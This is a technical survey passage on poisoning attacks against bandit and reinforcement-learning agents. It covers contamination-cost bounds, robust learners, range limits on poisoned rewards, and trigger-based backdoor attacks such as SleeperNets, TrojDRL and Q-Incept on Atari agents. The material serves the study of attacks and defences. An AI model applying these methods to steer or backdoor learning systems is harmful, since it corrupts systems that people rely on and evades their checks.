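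An ε-greedy learner can require less poisoning than UCB in this setting, although it requires more when the attacker can make unlimited changes. It compares only averages, without bonuses, so the number of records needed to suppress a competitor grows like 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ². The best attack then divides its records equally between promotion and suppression. When ε falls as 1/t, the attacker needs at most of order √(TK log T) records. With ten actions and a million rounds, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives about 31,000 records, compared with 124,000 for UCB. For the ε-greedy case, they assume that the log contains no genuine records, and they prove no matching lower bound.

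### The bounds side by side

The table omits constant factors. The total-contamination rows treat K as fixed, and the upper bounds for UCB and Thompson sampling with unlimited changes also omit log log T factors.

| Learner | Limits on the attacker | Cost measure | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε falling as 1/t | None | Total contamination | log T | log T |
| ε-greedy, fixed ε | None | Total contamination | T | T |
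| UCB | None | Total contamination | g + σ√log T | g + σ√log T |
| Thompson sampling | None | Total contamination | g + σ + √log T | g + √log T |
| Any with regret of order log T | Does not know the algorithm | Total contamination | log T | None for every such learner |
| UCB | Rewards in [0, 1], target's mean above 0 | Total contamination | log T | Every power of log T below the first |
| Any with regret of order T^α | Rewards in [0, 1], target may be at the worst value, does not know the algorithm | Total contamination | T^((1+α)/2) | T^((1+α)/2) |
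| UCB | Fake records before deployment, target well above the floor | Number of records | K log T | K log T |
| UCB | Fake records before deployment, target near the floor | Number of records | T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) | T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) |
| ε-greedy, ε falling as 1/t | Fake records before deployment | Number of records | √(TK log T) | None proved |

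## What must an attacker spend in total on a learner that moves between states?

The contamination needed to attack a bandit learner depends on its exploration rule. For learners that move between states, Rakhsha and colleagues prove a bound that requires knowing only the learner's regret. An attacker can install the target policy in any no-regret learner with total contamination that grows no faster than that regret. Many algorithms guarantee regret of order √T, so contamination of order √T is enough to install the policy in them.

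The attack uses the non-target-only edit from the one-off problem, subtracting χ from the reward for each action that the target policy does not take. The attacker computes χ in advance from the true environment and doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm.

### From regret to off-target steps

Under the false rewards, the target policy's average reward per step, ρ, exceeds every other policy's by at least m. The first part of the proof shows that each off-target step then adds a minimum amount to the learner's regret.

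Let V(s) be the extra reward the learner can expect in the long run from starting in state s instead of an average state, if it follows the target policy. When the learner takes the target action in s, its expected reward plus the expected V of the next state equals V(s) + ρ. When it takes another action, the sum falls short of this by

[ρ(target) − ρ(neighbour)] / μ(s).

As before, the neighbour takes the other action in s and agrees with the target elsewhere, and μ(s) is the share of steps it spends in s. The numerator is at least m. If μmax is the largest μ(s) for any neighbour, the learner loses at least m/μmax on each off-target step.

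The learner's expected regret over T steps is the sum of these losses plus the change in V between the first state and the last. That change can't exceed 2‖V‖∞ in either direction, where ‖V‖∞ is the largest absolute value of V. In expectation, therefore,

off-target steps ≤ (μmax/m) · (regret + 2‖V‖∞).

### From off-target steps to total contamination

The attacker pays at most ‖χ‖∞ for each off-target step, so

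total contamination ≤ ‖χ‖∞ · (μmax/m) · (regret + 2‖V‖∞).

In the earlier environment, the learner is in state Y on one step in ten and in state X otherwise, whatever it does. In Y, the better action gives 1 and the target action gives 0.5. If X gives 0 and m = 0.1, then χ is 1.5, so the attacker lowers the better action's reward from 1 to −0.5. Since μmax is 0.1, the learner loses m/μmax = 0.1/0.1 = 1 on each off-target step.

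Suppose the learner's regret under the false rewards is 1,000 after a million steps. If each step's state is independent of the last, 2‖V‖∞ is 0.9. The learner then takes at most 1,001 off-target steps, and the attack costs at most about 1,501, or 0.0015 per step. If regret grows like √T, the total after 100 million steps is about 15,000, or 0.00015 per step. An attacker who instead raised the target action's reward by 1.5 would spend about 150,000 in the first million steps.

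These figures assume a regret of exactly √T, and real guarantees are much weaker. Rakhsha and colleagues cite the guarantee for UCRL, an optimistic learner for tasks that never end. With probability 1 − δ, its regret is at most

34 · D|S| · √(|A| T log(T/δ)),

where D, the diameter, is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. In this example D is 10. With δ = 0.05, the bound on regret after a million steps is 3.9 million, although the learner could lose only about 100,000 by choosing wrongly every time. The guarantee says nothing useful until about 2.3 billion steps. The theorem therefore establishes how the cost grows, but an attacker could not use it to set a budget for a run of ordinary length.

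The regret in the formula is measured in the poisoned environment, where the attacker has made the target better than the alternatives by a clear margin. Some learners have regret of order log T when the best action in every state has such a margin. Against them, the same attack costs only order log T, as it does against many bandit learners. If the learner has only a worst-case guarantee, the theorem gives a cost of √T.

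### How large should the margin be?

With a larger margin, the learner loses more reward on each off-target step, so it takes fewer of them. But the attacker has to change the reward by more each time. In the example, χ = 0.5 + 10m, and the poisoned reward for the better action is 0.5 − 10m.

A large margin also raises the learner's regret bound, because it pushes the poisoned reward far below the genuine ones and so widens the range of rewards. Standard regret bounds assume that this range is known, and they grow in proportion to its width. The table below omits the small term 2‖V‖∞ and uses R for the learner's regret bound when the range has width 1.

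| Margin m | Change per off-target step | Width of reward range | Bound on off-target steps | Bound on total contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5R | 3R |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 | R | R |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | R | 1.5R |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10 | R | 10.5R |

Up to a margin of 0.05, the poisoned reward stays within the range of the other rewards, so a larger margin reduces both bounds. Beyond 0.05, a larger margin also widens the range, which exactly cancels the benefit. The bound on off-target steps then stops falling, while the attacker has to change the reward more at each such step.

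This calculation concerns the guarantee, and an actual learner may respond differently. For example, the attack on a UCB bandit learner that changes rewards least in total makes one very large cut. An attacker would also do better with a larger margin against a learner whose regret shrinks as gaps widen. But a learner built for rewards between 0 and 1 has no guarantee once it receives a reward of −9.5, so the theorem would no longer apply.

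### Simulations with four and nine states

Rakhsha and colleagues attacked UCRL in their four-state chain and nine-state navigation task. They set the margin to 0.1 and the one reward they had varied in the earlier experiments to −2.5, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In these first runs they poisoned only rewards, and they attacked transitions in separate runs.

When the attack changed only the rewards of non-target actions, the share of off-target steps and the average cost per step both fell over time. The total cost grew linearly when the attack could also change the rewards of target actions, although this freedom had looked better in the one-off problem.

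The extended version of the paper repeats the comparison with attacks that poison rewards and transitions together. The cost therefore combines both kinds of change, weighting those to rewards by 3 and those to transition probabilities by 1. As before, the averages for UCRL kept falling when the attack altered only non-target actions, and the total cost grew linearly when it also altered target actions.

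Rakhsha and colleagues also attacked a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant exploration rate of 0.001. Its averages fell at first and then levelled off. For discounted rewards, their theorem replaces regret with the number of steps at which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. If the Q-learner's estimates become accurate after N steps, the bound on that number is

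N + ε(T − N).

The second term grows linearly with T. With two actions and ε = 0.001, a Q-learner deviates from the target policy on one step in 2,000, even after learning it. That is 500 deviations in a million steps, fewer than the √T = 1,000 of an idealised no-regret learner. The Q-learner's deviations exceed √T only after four million steps, so a short experiment could suggest that a learner with constant exploration takes little poisoning to attack.

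In the runs, the average cost of a non-target-only attack on UCRL falls as T grows, which confirms that the total cost grows more slowly than T. This is not a test of the √T rate, because the average would also fall if the total grew like log T or T^0.9.

### Is √T the least an attacker can spend?

Rangi and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same order for episodic tasks, and argue that no attack can improve on it in general. Their argument relies on a learner whose regret under total contamination C is at most of order √T + C², ignoring logarithms. With no attack, C is zero and the regret is at most of order √T, which is good by the usual standard.

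If the contamination C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and so does the learner's regret. A learner that followed a clearly worse target policy in nearly every episode would have regret proportional to T, so the attack must have failed. Ignoring constants, contamination of 100 over a million episodes adds 10,000 to the regret bound, or 0.01 per episode. Contamination of 1,000 adds a million, or 1 per episode, so the bound no longer rules out a successful attack.

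The √T + C² bound comes from *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021), which proposes two learners. Rangi and colleagues attribute the bound to the first, BARBAR-RL, but Chen and colleagues prove it for the second, Brute-Force-Policy-Elimination-RL. The difference matters because an attacker who sees the learner's actions can steer BARBAR-RL with total corruption much smaller than √T. If every other policy trails the best one by a fixed amount, BARBAR-RL's regret grows only like a power of log T. An attacker who can give the target policy such a lead with a fixed false reward function therefore needs only that much total corruption.

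Brute-Force-Policy-Elimination-RL, by contrast, rejects policies slowly. It estimates the value of each candidate policy over a long block of episodes, then permanently drops those whose estimates fall too far below the best one. To account for poisoning, it allows a gap of about √T divided by the number of episodes in the block, where T is the total number of episodes. If T is a million, the allowed gap is 0.1 after a block of 10,000 episodes and 0.01 after a block of 100,000, ignoring constants and the usual allowance for noise. An attacker who has spent less than √T cannot shift the averages enough to make the learner drop the best policy.

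This proves a high attack cost for one learner with √T regret, not for all of them. The UCB bandit learner also has regret of at most order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and a bandit is an environment with one state and one-step episodes. Yet in the earlier example, an attacker could steer the UCB learner for ten million rounds at a total cost of 2.2, when √T would be 3,162. Rangi and colleagues also credit Rakhsha and colleagues with showing that reward poisoning requires a cost of order √T, but the theorem for online learners gives only an upper bound.

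The learner behind the lower bound is not practical either. Its computation grows with the number of policies, which is 2^50, or about 10^15, for five states, two actions and ten steps per episode. The lower bound holds however slow the learner is, but a defender would need a faster algorithm.

### Does the attacker see the action first?

Researchers on corruption-robust learning design learners whose regret rises gradually as an attacker corrupts more of their data. Many of their guarantees don't directly give lower bounds on the corruption needed by the attacker in the middle, because they are proved for an attacker who has to choose the corruption for an episode before seeing what the learner does in it. The attacker in the middle chooses after seeing the action.

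How researchers count total corruption depends on whether the attacker acts before or after seeing the learner's action. Chen and colleagues measure reward corruption at each step by the largest change to any state–action pair, whether or not the learner visits that pair. In the earlier example, the attack lowers A's reward by 0.6 each time the learner takes A, which happens 50 times in 10,000 rounds. An attacker who sees each action can leave the reward function alone whenever the learner takes B, so the total is 30. An attacker who commits first has to lower A's reward in all 10,000 rounds, which brings the total to 6,000.

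*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) started this line of work for environments with many states. The attacker commits first, and the learner does not know C, the number of corrupted episodes. The attacker can concentrate all the corruption at the start, when ordinary optimistic learners do most of their exploring and can suffer lasting damage.

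Their main algorithm, listed in the table as the layered learner, runs several learners in parallel, each more tolerant of corruption than the last. The less tolerant ones find good actions quickly, and the more tolerant ones correct their mistakes. The table also includes their simple adaptation of UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm. The table omits logarithms and the effects of the horizon and the numbers of states and actions, and it assumes that the attacker corrupts only rewards.

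| Learner | Does the attacker see the action first? | Meaning of C | Does the learner know C? | Regret bound | C must grow more slowly than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered learner | No | Corrupted episodes | No | (C + 1)(√T + C), or less with clear gaps | √T |
| Adapted UCBVI | No | Corrupted episodes | No, but C must stay below a preset limit of order √T | √T | √T |
| BARBAR-RL | No | Largest change to any pair at each step, summed | No | √T + C, or less with clear gaps | T |
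| Brute-Force-Policy-Elimination-RL | Yes | As for BARBAR-RL, but chosen after the action | No | √T + C² | √T |

BARBAR-RL resists an attacker who commits before the learner draws a policy, because it never rejects a policy for good. It keeps trying policies that look bad, at random and less often the worse they look, so a policy that looks bad because of early corruption can recover. Chen and colleagues point out that this randomness no longer helps if the attacker can see which policy the learner has drawn, because the attacker can then save its budget for the episodes that matter.

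Only the last row describes an attacker who sees the action, so only that row supports a lower bound for the standard threat model. The other rows would apply to an attacker who must replace a simulator's reward function before each episode, with the whole replacement counted toward the total.

Chen and colleagues conjecture, based on a result by Bogunovic and colleagues for linear bandits, that a learner with √T regret cannot avoid the C² term when the attacker sees the action. The upper bound on the attacker's cost leads to the same conclusion for a learner whose regret is of order √t at every step t. With a budget of C, the attacker can steer such a learner for about C² steps, so a budget of 1,000 lasts about a million steps, ignoring constants. By the time the attacker stops, the learner has lost an amount proportional to C² by following a worse policy.

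### What does robustness cost a learner that nobody attacks?

Rakhsha and colleagues' theorem also limits what a defender can achieve. The cost of their attack is at most a constant times the learner's regret in the poisoned environment, which the learner cannot distinguish from a genuine environment with the same rewards. If the attack cost is high, the learner must therefore also have high regret in that genuine environment, where nobody is attacking it.

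In the example with states X and Y, the constant is 1.5. A designer who wants every successful attack with this margin to cost at least 10,000 over a million steps would need a learner whose regret is at least about 6,666 in an unpoisoned environment where the target action gives 0.5 and the other action gives −0.5. A learner that explores at a fixed rate is the extreme case, since its regret and the cost of steering it both grow linearly with T.

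A bandit with two actions shows where the extra regret comes from. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.5, both without noise. Suppose the designer wants the learner to withstand contamination of up to 1,000. After n tries of an action, that much contamination could have shifted its average reward by up to 1,000/n, so the learner adds 1,000/n to the average as a bonus.

If nobody attacks, the learner keeps choosing B occasionally until B's bonus falls to about 0.5. That takes 2,000 tries, each losing 0.5, so the regret is 1,000. To install B, an attacker would have to cancel both A's bonus and its true advantage. After n tries of A, this takes 0.5n + 1,000 in contamination, so no attack can succeed with less than 1,000. In this example, the learner's regret without an attack equals the contamination it can withstand.

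Brute-Force-Policy-Elimination-RL has the same tradeoff. Over T = 1,000,000 episodes, it needs a block of about 10,000 to reject a policy that is worse by 0.1 per episode, and it could lose about 1,000 in reward by trying that policy throughout the block. Ignoring constants, an ordinary learner would reject the policy after log T/0.1², or about 1,400, tries and lose about 140. Both learners have the same worst-case rate, √T, but only the ordinary one can do much better in an easy environment.

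With five states, two actions and a million steps, the adapted UCBVI algorithm withstands up to about 316 corrupted episodes, and its regret bound without corruption matches the best worst-case bounds. But Lykouris and colleagues report that this approach gives no improvement when the gaps between actions are clear. They also describe a variant for environments with linear structure, which requires the designer to set a limit on corrupted episodes in advance. Its regret bound grows in proportion to that limit, even if no corruption occurs.

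Their layered learner seems to escape the trade-off, but only because the attacker commits before seeing its actions. When the gaps are clear, the learner's regret without corruption is of order log T, and it can withstand any number of corrupted episodes that grows more slowly than √T. An attacker who saw the actions could create a clear gap in favour of the target and then steer the learner at a cost of order log T.

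Designers also want robustness to reduce a learner's performance only when someone is attacking it. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) runs several copies of a learner, each built for a different level of corruption, and compares their rewards after adjusting for how often each one acts. If the rewards differ by more than the assumed levels allow, the learner can infer that the true level is higher. This test can detect corruption that affects the copies differently, but not a fixed false reward function that has been in place from the start, because every copy then learns in the same false environment.

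## Which targets are out of reach when poisoned rewards must look normal?

The attacks in the previous section lower rewards as far as they need to. In the example with states X and Y, the attacker reports a reward of −0.5, which is easy to detect because every genuine reward is between 0 and 1. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) describe a detector that flags any reward below the lowest or above the highest genuine value, so it never flags a genuine reward. They also note that many implementations clip or rescale rewards to a narrow interval before learning, which removes extreme values even if nobody is looking for an attack.

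To avoid detection, an attacker has to keep every poisoned reward in the normal range. Against bandit learners, this means an attack needs more poisoning, but the attacker can still install any target whose mean reward is above the bottom of that range. Rangi and colleagues prove that some targets are impossible to install if the learner moves between states. Their theorem covers non-target-only attacks, which change rewards only when the learner takes a non-target action, and it requires the target action to be strictly best in every state at every step.

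### Two states and two steps

The proof is a small example with two states, s1 and s2, and episodes that last two steps. In each state, the learner can stay or switch to the other state. The target policy is always to stay.

| State | Mean reward for staying (target) | Mean reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| s2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Starting from s1, the target policy earns 0.25 twice, or 0.5 in total. A learner that first switches and then stays earns the reward for switching plus 0.6 at the second step. The attacker can lower the reward for switching from 1 to 0, but no further, and it can't change the 0.6 because the target policy also stays in s2. Switching first therefore earns at least 0.6, which is at least 0.1 more than the target policy earns.

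Adapting to the learner does not help the attacker, who still cannot make the reward for switching negative. If the attack is fixed, each episode in which the learner follows the target from s1 adds at least 0.1 to the learner's regret. A no-regret learner that always starts in s1 can therefore follow the target in only o(T) episodes.

Without the range limit, the attacker could set the reward for switching to −0.2. Switching first would then be worth 0.4, and the target would be the best policy.

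Longer episodes make this target harder to install. Over ten steps, the target earns 2.5 from s1, while switching once and then staying earns at least 5.4. The attacker would need a reward below −2.9 to cancel the difference.

### A test for any target

The same reasoning gives a general test, although Rangi and colleagues do not write it out. Because the attacker leaves the target actions' rewards alone, the target policy has the same value under the poisoned rewards as under the true ones. Let V_h(s) be that value from state s at step h. A learner that takes another action a once and then returns to the target receives the poisoned reward for a, plus the expected value of the next state. The attacker does best to make that reward 0. The target can therefore be strictly best only if, for every state, step and non-target action,

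V_h(s) > E[V_{h+1}(next state) | s, a].

This condition is also sufficient. If the attacker sets every non-target reward to 0, the target action is strictly best at the last step. By backward induction, the condition makes it strictly best at each earlier step too. If the lowest normal reward is L instead of 0, the right-hand side increases by L.

The target action's immediate reward, measured from the floor, must exceed the future reward the learner would gain by deviating. At s1 the immediate reward is 0.25 and the future gain is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the target fails this condition.

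In a bandit, every action leads back to the same state, so there is no future gain and the condition requires only that the target's mean be above the floor. The same is true of states X and Y, where the next state does not depend on the action. The range limit can rule out a target only if the learner's action affects the next state.

Even then, many targets pass, because deviating once can't gain more future reward than H − 1 times the difference between the highest and lowest target rewards. For example, a target whose rewards all lie between 0.5 and 0.55 passes in any ten-step task, since its lowest possible reward, 0.5, is more than the limit on that gain, 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. Rangi and colleagues' summary table lists reward manipulation in the bounded-reward setting as "infeasible", but the theorem shows only that some environments have a target the attacker cannot install.

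In the five-state chain, the target of bumping the left wall forever is out of reach. With discounting, the right-hand side of the test becomes L plus γ times the expected value of the next state. At the left end, moving right is worth 0.385 and bumping the wall forever is worth −1. The attacker can't lower the value of moving right, because the reward for that move is −0.1, which is already the floor. Even if the attacker broke the non-target-only rule and cut the reward for reaching the goal to −0.1, walking there would be worth −0.34, which is still more than bumping the wall. To install the target without that cut, the attacker has to raise the reward for bumping by more than 0.139 at every step the learner spends at the wall.

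### Where episodes start

In the two-state example, the target policy is impossible to install only because the attacker may not change the rewards of target actions. If the attacker could change them, the cost of the attack would depend on where episodes start. The calculations below are not in Rangi and colleagues' paper.

Suppose first that the attacker may raise the reward for staying in s1. Once that reward is above 0.3, two steps in s1 earn more than 0.6, so the target is better than switching. All the rewards still look normal. But the attack costs 0.05 per step, or about 0.1 per episode that starts in s1, for as long as the learner follows the target. If every episode starts there, the total cost is about 100,000 after a million episodes.

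If every episode starts in s1, the attacker can succeed while changing the rewards much less. The attacker lowers the reward for staying in s2 from 0.6 to 0.3 and makes both switching rewards 0. Switching from s1 and then staying is now worth 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the target. The target action is strictly best in both states at both steps, so the attack meets Rangi and colleagues' standard of success.

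This attack breaks the non-target-only rule because it changes the reward for staying in s2, which is a target action. The rule exists because the learner repeats target actions forever, so the cost of poisoning them would keep growing. But a learner that starts in s1 and follows the target never reaches s2, so this attack has a cost only when the learner deviates. If the learner switches and then stays, the attack cost is 1.3 and the deviation adds 0.2 to the learner's regret. No other deviation has a higher ratio of attack cost to regret, so the total cost is at most 6.5 times the regret. With a regret of 1,000 after a million episodes, the total is at most 6,500, instead of 100,000.

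If every episode starts in s2, the attacker can leave the target actions' rewards unchanged. Once the attacker has set both switching rewards to 0, staying twice earns 1.2, while switching first earns at most 0.25. The general test still rejects this target, but only because of s1 at the first step, which never occurs.

When some episodes start in each state, the total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows in proportion to T. The learner regularly takes both target actions, and any fixed false reward function has to close the gap of 0.1 by changing the reward for at least one of them. If a share p of episodes start in s1, raising the reward there changes rewards by an average of 0.1p per episode. Lowering the reward for staying in s2 at the second step changes them by an average of 0.1(1 − p). When only one episode in a hundred starts in s1, the smaller change averages about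 0.001 per episode, or 1,000 over a million episodes.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, who count only the states that the target policy visits, report a best possible margin of −0.1 for this example. That figure is correct for mixed starts with rewards between 0 and 1. If every episode started in s1, the best margin would be 0.25, because the attacker could lower the rewards in s2. Their test also limits the combined size of the rewards at each step instead of their range. In this example, that limit would allow a reward of −1.8 for switching, more than enough to install the target.

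### A limit on range and a limit on change

Zhang and colleagues' limit Δ restricts the size of each change to a reward, not the resulting value. If normal rewards are never below 0, an attacker with Δ = 0.2 can still lower a reward of 0 to −0.2, which a range check would detect. A range limit would let the attacker lower a reward of 1 to 0, but not lower a reward that is already 0.

Neither limit is always stricter than the other. In the two-state example, an attacker that keeps rewards between 0 and 1 can lower each switching reward by 1 and still can't install the target without changing a target action's reward. An attacker that may change all four rewards needs only a Δ just above 0.375. It can then raise the reward for staying in s1 to just above 0.625 and lower the rewards for switching to just below 0.625, so that staying is slightly better in both states. All four rewards look normal,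 but the cost is linear in T. If this attacker couldn't change the target actions' rewards, it would need a Δ above 1.1, to bring the reward for switching from s1 below −0.1.

The two limits also rule out different targets. Under a limit on change, a target is hard to install if its suboptimality gap g is large. Under a range limit with a non-target-only attack, g has no direct effect, because the test does not use the true rewards of the other actions. If the true switching rewards in the example were both 0, the target would be only 0.1 worse than the best policy, but the attacker still could not install it. By contrast, a bandit target with a mean just above 0 passes the test even if the alternative gives 1.

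### Controlling actions as well as rewards

An attacker that can also control which action the environment carries out can install these targets. In Rangi and colleagues' combined attack, whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The learner ends up where the target action would have taken it, so it gains nothing in the future by deviating and loses the target action's immediate reward.

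In the example, a learner in s1 that tries to switch receives 0 and remains in s1. If it then stays, it earns 0.25, for a total of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The attack works for every target whose mean rewards are all above 0, and the attacker does not need to know the environment.

As before, each off-target step adds at least a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so the number of such steps is at most the regret divided by that amount. Here the amount is the smallest mean target reward. Against a learner with regret of order √T, the attacker needs reward contamination of order √T and order √T substituted actions. Rangi and colleagues use the previous section's argument about a corruption-robust learner to show that this rate is the best possible in general.

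The expected contamination equals the learner's expected regret under the attack, which is a more exact result than the paper's theorem gives. Whenever the learner chooses an off-target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and deletes the reward it produces. The learner's regret rises by the same amount on average. If the regret is 1,000 after a million episodes starting in s1, the attacker changes rewards by about 1,000 in total and substitutes about 4,000 actions.

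The same example shows that control over actions alone is not always enough. When the learner tries to switch from s1, it can earn 1.6 if the attacker allows the switch and 0.5 if the attacker makes it stay. Following the target also earns 0.5, so the attacker can achieve at best a tie. The learner might keep choosing to switch forever, and the attacker would have to substitute the action every time. The environment would behave as if the learner had adopted the target policy, but only while the attack continued.

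Rangi and colleagues contrast these failures with bandits, citing earlier attacks that succeed by changing only rewards or only actions. The contrast holds for reward attacks, but for action attacks it depends on the target, because a tie can also occur in a bandit, which has only one state. If action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.5 and the target is B, replacing A with B makes the two actions look equally good. To make A look worse than B, the attacker needs a third action that is worse than B.

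### Deep learners under a range limit

Most evidence on range limits for neural-network learners comes from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the learner take a particular action whenever it sees a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, and behave normally otherwise. The attacker inserts the trigger at a small share of training steps and alters the data there. Backdoors differ from the target policies discussed so far, but a range limit obstructs them for a similar reason.

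Rathbun and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The target action ends the episode with no reward, while the other leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The attacker can change only the reward for the choice itself. If poisoned rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the best it can do is give 1 for the target action and 0 for the alternative. The target action is then worth 1, and the alternative is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Unlike in Rangi and colleagues' theorem, the attacker may raise the target action's reward here, but the limit of 1 is too low to make that action the better choice.

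Rathbun and colleagues tested two earlier attacks, SleeperNets and TrojDRL, with poisoned rewards restricted to the range of genuine rewards seen so far. Both attacks alter rewards, and TrojDRL also makes the learner take the target action more often during training. The learner was PPO, a widely used deep learning algorithm. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same two attacks on four of the same Atari games with much larger reward changes. The table shows how often the trained learner took the target action when it saw the trigger.

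| Game | SleeperNets, large changes | SleeperNets, normal range | TrojDRL, large changes | TrojDRL, normal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 100% | 55.6% | 88.2% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 100% | 0% | 95.7% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 100% | 11.3% | 98.6% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 99.3% |

The figures compared here come from two papers, and each is an average of only five training runs. Results sometimes varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for SleeperNets on Q*bert in the normal range. The falls in Frogger and Pacman are still too large for that variation to explain. In *Adversarial Inception*, the same attacks also succeeded less than 6 per cent of the time in a network-defence task and a motorway-merging task, but 87 and 54 per cent of the time in a task with a slow-moving robotic car.

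These differences fit the idea that limiting the range of poisoned rewards protects a learner only where its actions have lasting consequences. Rathbun and colleagues note that a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without harm, while one wrong move in Frogger can end the attempt. They offer this as a likely explanation but did not measure how much future reward the learner lost by taking each target action.

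Poisoning more steps did not make up for the limit on poisoned rewards. In the network-defence task, Rathbun and colleagues raised the share of poisoned steps from 0.5 to 2 per cent, and neither attack's success rate exceeded 6 per cent. In Frogger, SleeperNets' success rate fell from 46 per cent to zero as poisoning increased.

Control over actions made up for the limit on rewards, as in Rangi and colleagues' second theorem. Rathbun and colleagues' own attack, Q-Incept, keeps rewards in the normal range but also changes the learner's record of which action it took, so the learner credits the target action with another action's good results. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, this makes the target action worth 10 and the alternative 9. Q-Incept succeeded every time in the four Atari games and the car task, 93 per cent of the time in network defence and 62 per cent in motorway merging.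 In network defence, its success rate stayed below 5 per cent when Rathbun and colleagues left the recorded actions unchanged but kept the rest of the attack.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes an attack that changes only how the simulator responds to the learner's actions. Every reward is genuine, so a range check on rewards cannot detect the attack. If the learner does not take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator carries out random actions for a while, which usually earn less. This attack succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time in the same four games. It is consistent with Rangi and colleagues' result on action control because the attacker also intervenes when the learner takes the target action. Instead of carrying out that action, the simulator lets the learner choose again without the trigger, so obeying the trigger does not reduce the learner's reward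 during training.

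## Can a test tell in advance whether a target policy can be installed cheaply?

When a learner keeps a separate estimate for every action, an attacker can lower one action's reward without affecting the estimates for the others. When there are too many states or actions for separate estimates, the learner instead describes each action by a few numbers, called features, and applies what it learns about one action to others with similar features. Changing one action's reward then also shifts the learner's estimates for other actions, which makes some target policies impossible to install.

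### A target halfway between two other actions

In a linear bandit, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner estimates the weights. Suppose a recommender describes each film by two features, its shares of action and comedy. Film A is all action (1, 0), film B is all comedy (0, 1), and film C is half of each (½, ½). If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.3, the expected rewards are 0.9 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C.

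An attacker who wants the learner to recommend C can at best make it tie with A and B, because under any weights C's estimated reward is the average of theirs. For example, if the attacker lowers A to 0.5 and C stays at 0.6, B must rise to 0.7.

LinUCB, the standard optimistic learner for linear bandits, fits the weights by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. This bonus is a norm of the feature vector, so by the triangle inequality C's bonus is smaller than the average of A's and B's. C's estimate plus its bonus is therefore always lower than the same sum for at least one of A and B, so LinUCB never recommends C, however much the attacker changes the rewards.

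### The test for linear bandits

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turn this observation into a test for any target. Write x·θ for the reward of an action with features x under weights θ. The attacker looks for false weights θ† that give the target the largest possible lead m over every other action a:

maximise m, subject to

x_target·θ† ≥ x_a·θ† + m for every other action a,

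x_target·θ† = x_target·θ,

‖θ†‖ ≤ 1.

The equality leaves the target's own reward unchanged, as in any non-target-only attack. The last line limits the size of the false weights, and so of the false rewards. The largest possible lead is m* (ε* in the papers). Wang and colleagues prove that the target is attackable exactly when m* is positive.

If the size limit is set aside, the same test has a geometric form. If a random mixture of the other actions has average features equal to c times the target's, its average reward is c times the target's reward r, whatever the weights, so the target leads the mixture by r(1 − c). By linear-programming duality, the best lead m* is the smallest value of r(1 − c) over all such mixtures. For film C, an even mixture of A and B has c = 1, so m* is zero. If no such mixture exists, only the size limit restricts the attacker.

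In Wang and colleagues' example, the target has features (0, 1) and its rivals have (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the target's reward is 1 and the rivals' rewards are 3 and 1. An even mixture of the rivals has features (0, 2), twice the target's, so m* is 1 × (1 − 2) = −1. Without the rival (−1, 2), the attacker could use the false weights (−2, 1), which keep the target's reward at 1 and lower the remaining rival's to 0.

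Unlike film C, this target can be installed. If the attacker reports −0.1 for the target and −0.2 for both rivals, the rewards fit the weights (0, −0.1) and the target is best. But the attacker has to lower the target's reward by 1.1 at nearly every step, so the total change to the rewards grows linearly with T.

A target counts as attackable only if every no-regret learner can be steered towards it with total contamination of o(T). A target is therefore intrinsically robust if even one such learner resists, though others may still be vulnerable. Plain UCB, for example, ignores features and keeps a separate average for each film. An attacker could make it recommend C by lowering A's reward, with total contamination of order √log T. The recommender is safe only if its learner uses the features.

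### Actions made of several parts

*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a related test for problems in which each action is a set of parts, such as a route made of road links, and the learner sees the outcome of each part it uses. The test assigns every part outside the target its worst possible value and checks whether the target is then the best action. If the target is strictly best, it is attackable. If another action is strictly better, some no-regret learner resists the attack. To count as attackable, a target must have a cost that stays manageable as the number of parts grows, as well as when T grows, because the number of possible sets can be exponential in the number of parts.

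Suppose a target route includes three links that cost 0.8 each, and a detour around them has only two links. If no link can cost more than 1, the attacker can raise the cost of the detour to at most 2, which is still less than the 2.4 for the target's three links. This problem doesn't arise with spanning trees, which connect every point of a network without loops, because they all have the same number of links. Once the attacker raises the cost of every link outside the target tree to 1, the target at least ties with any other tree.

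Balasubramanian and colleagues tested routes on a network of 1,892 nodes taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For targets that failed the test, the attack's cost grew linearly with T and the learner almost never chose the target. For randomly generated targets, the cost grew more slowly than T.

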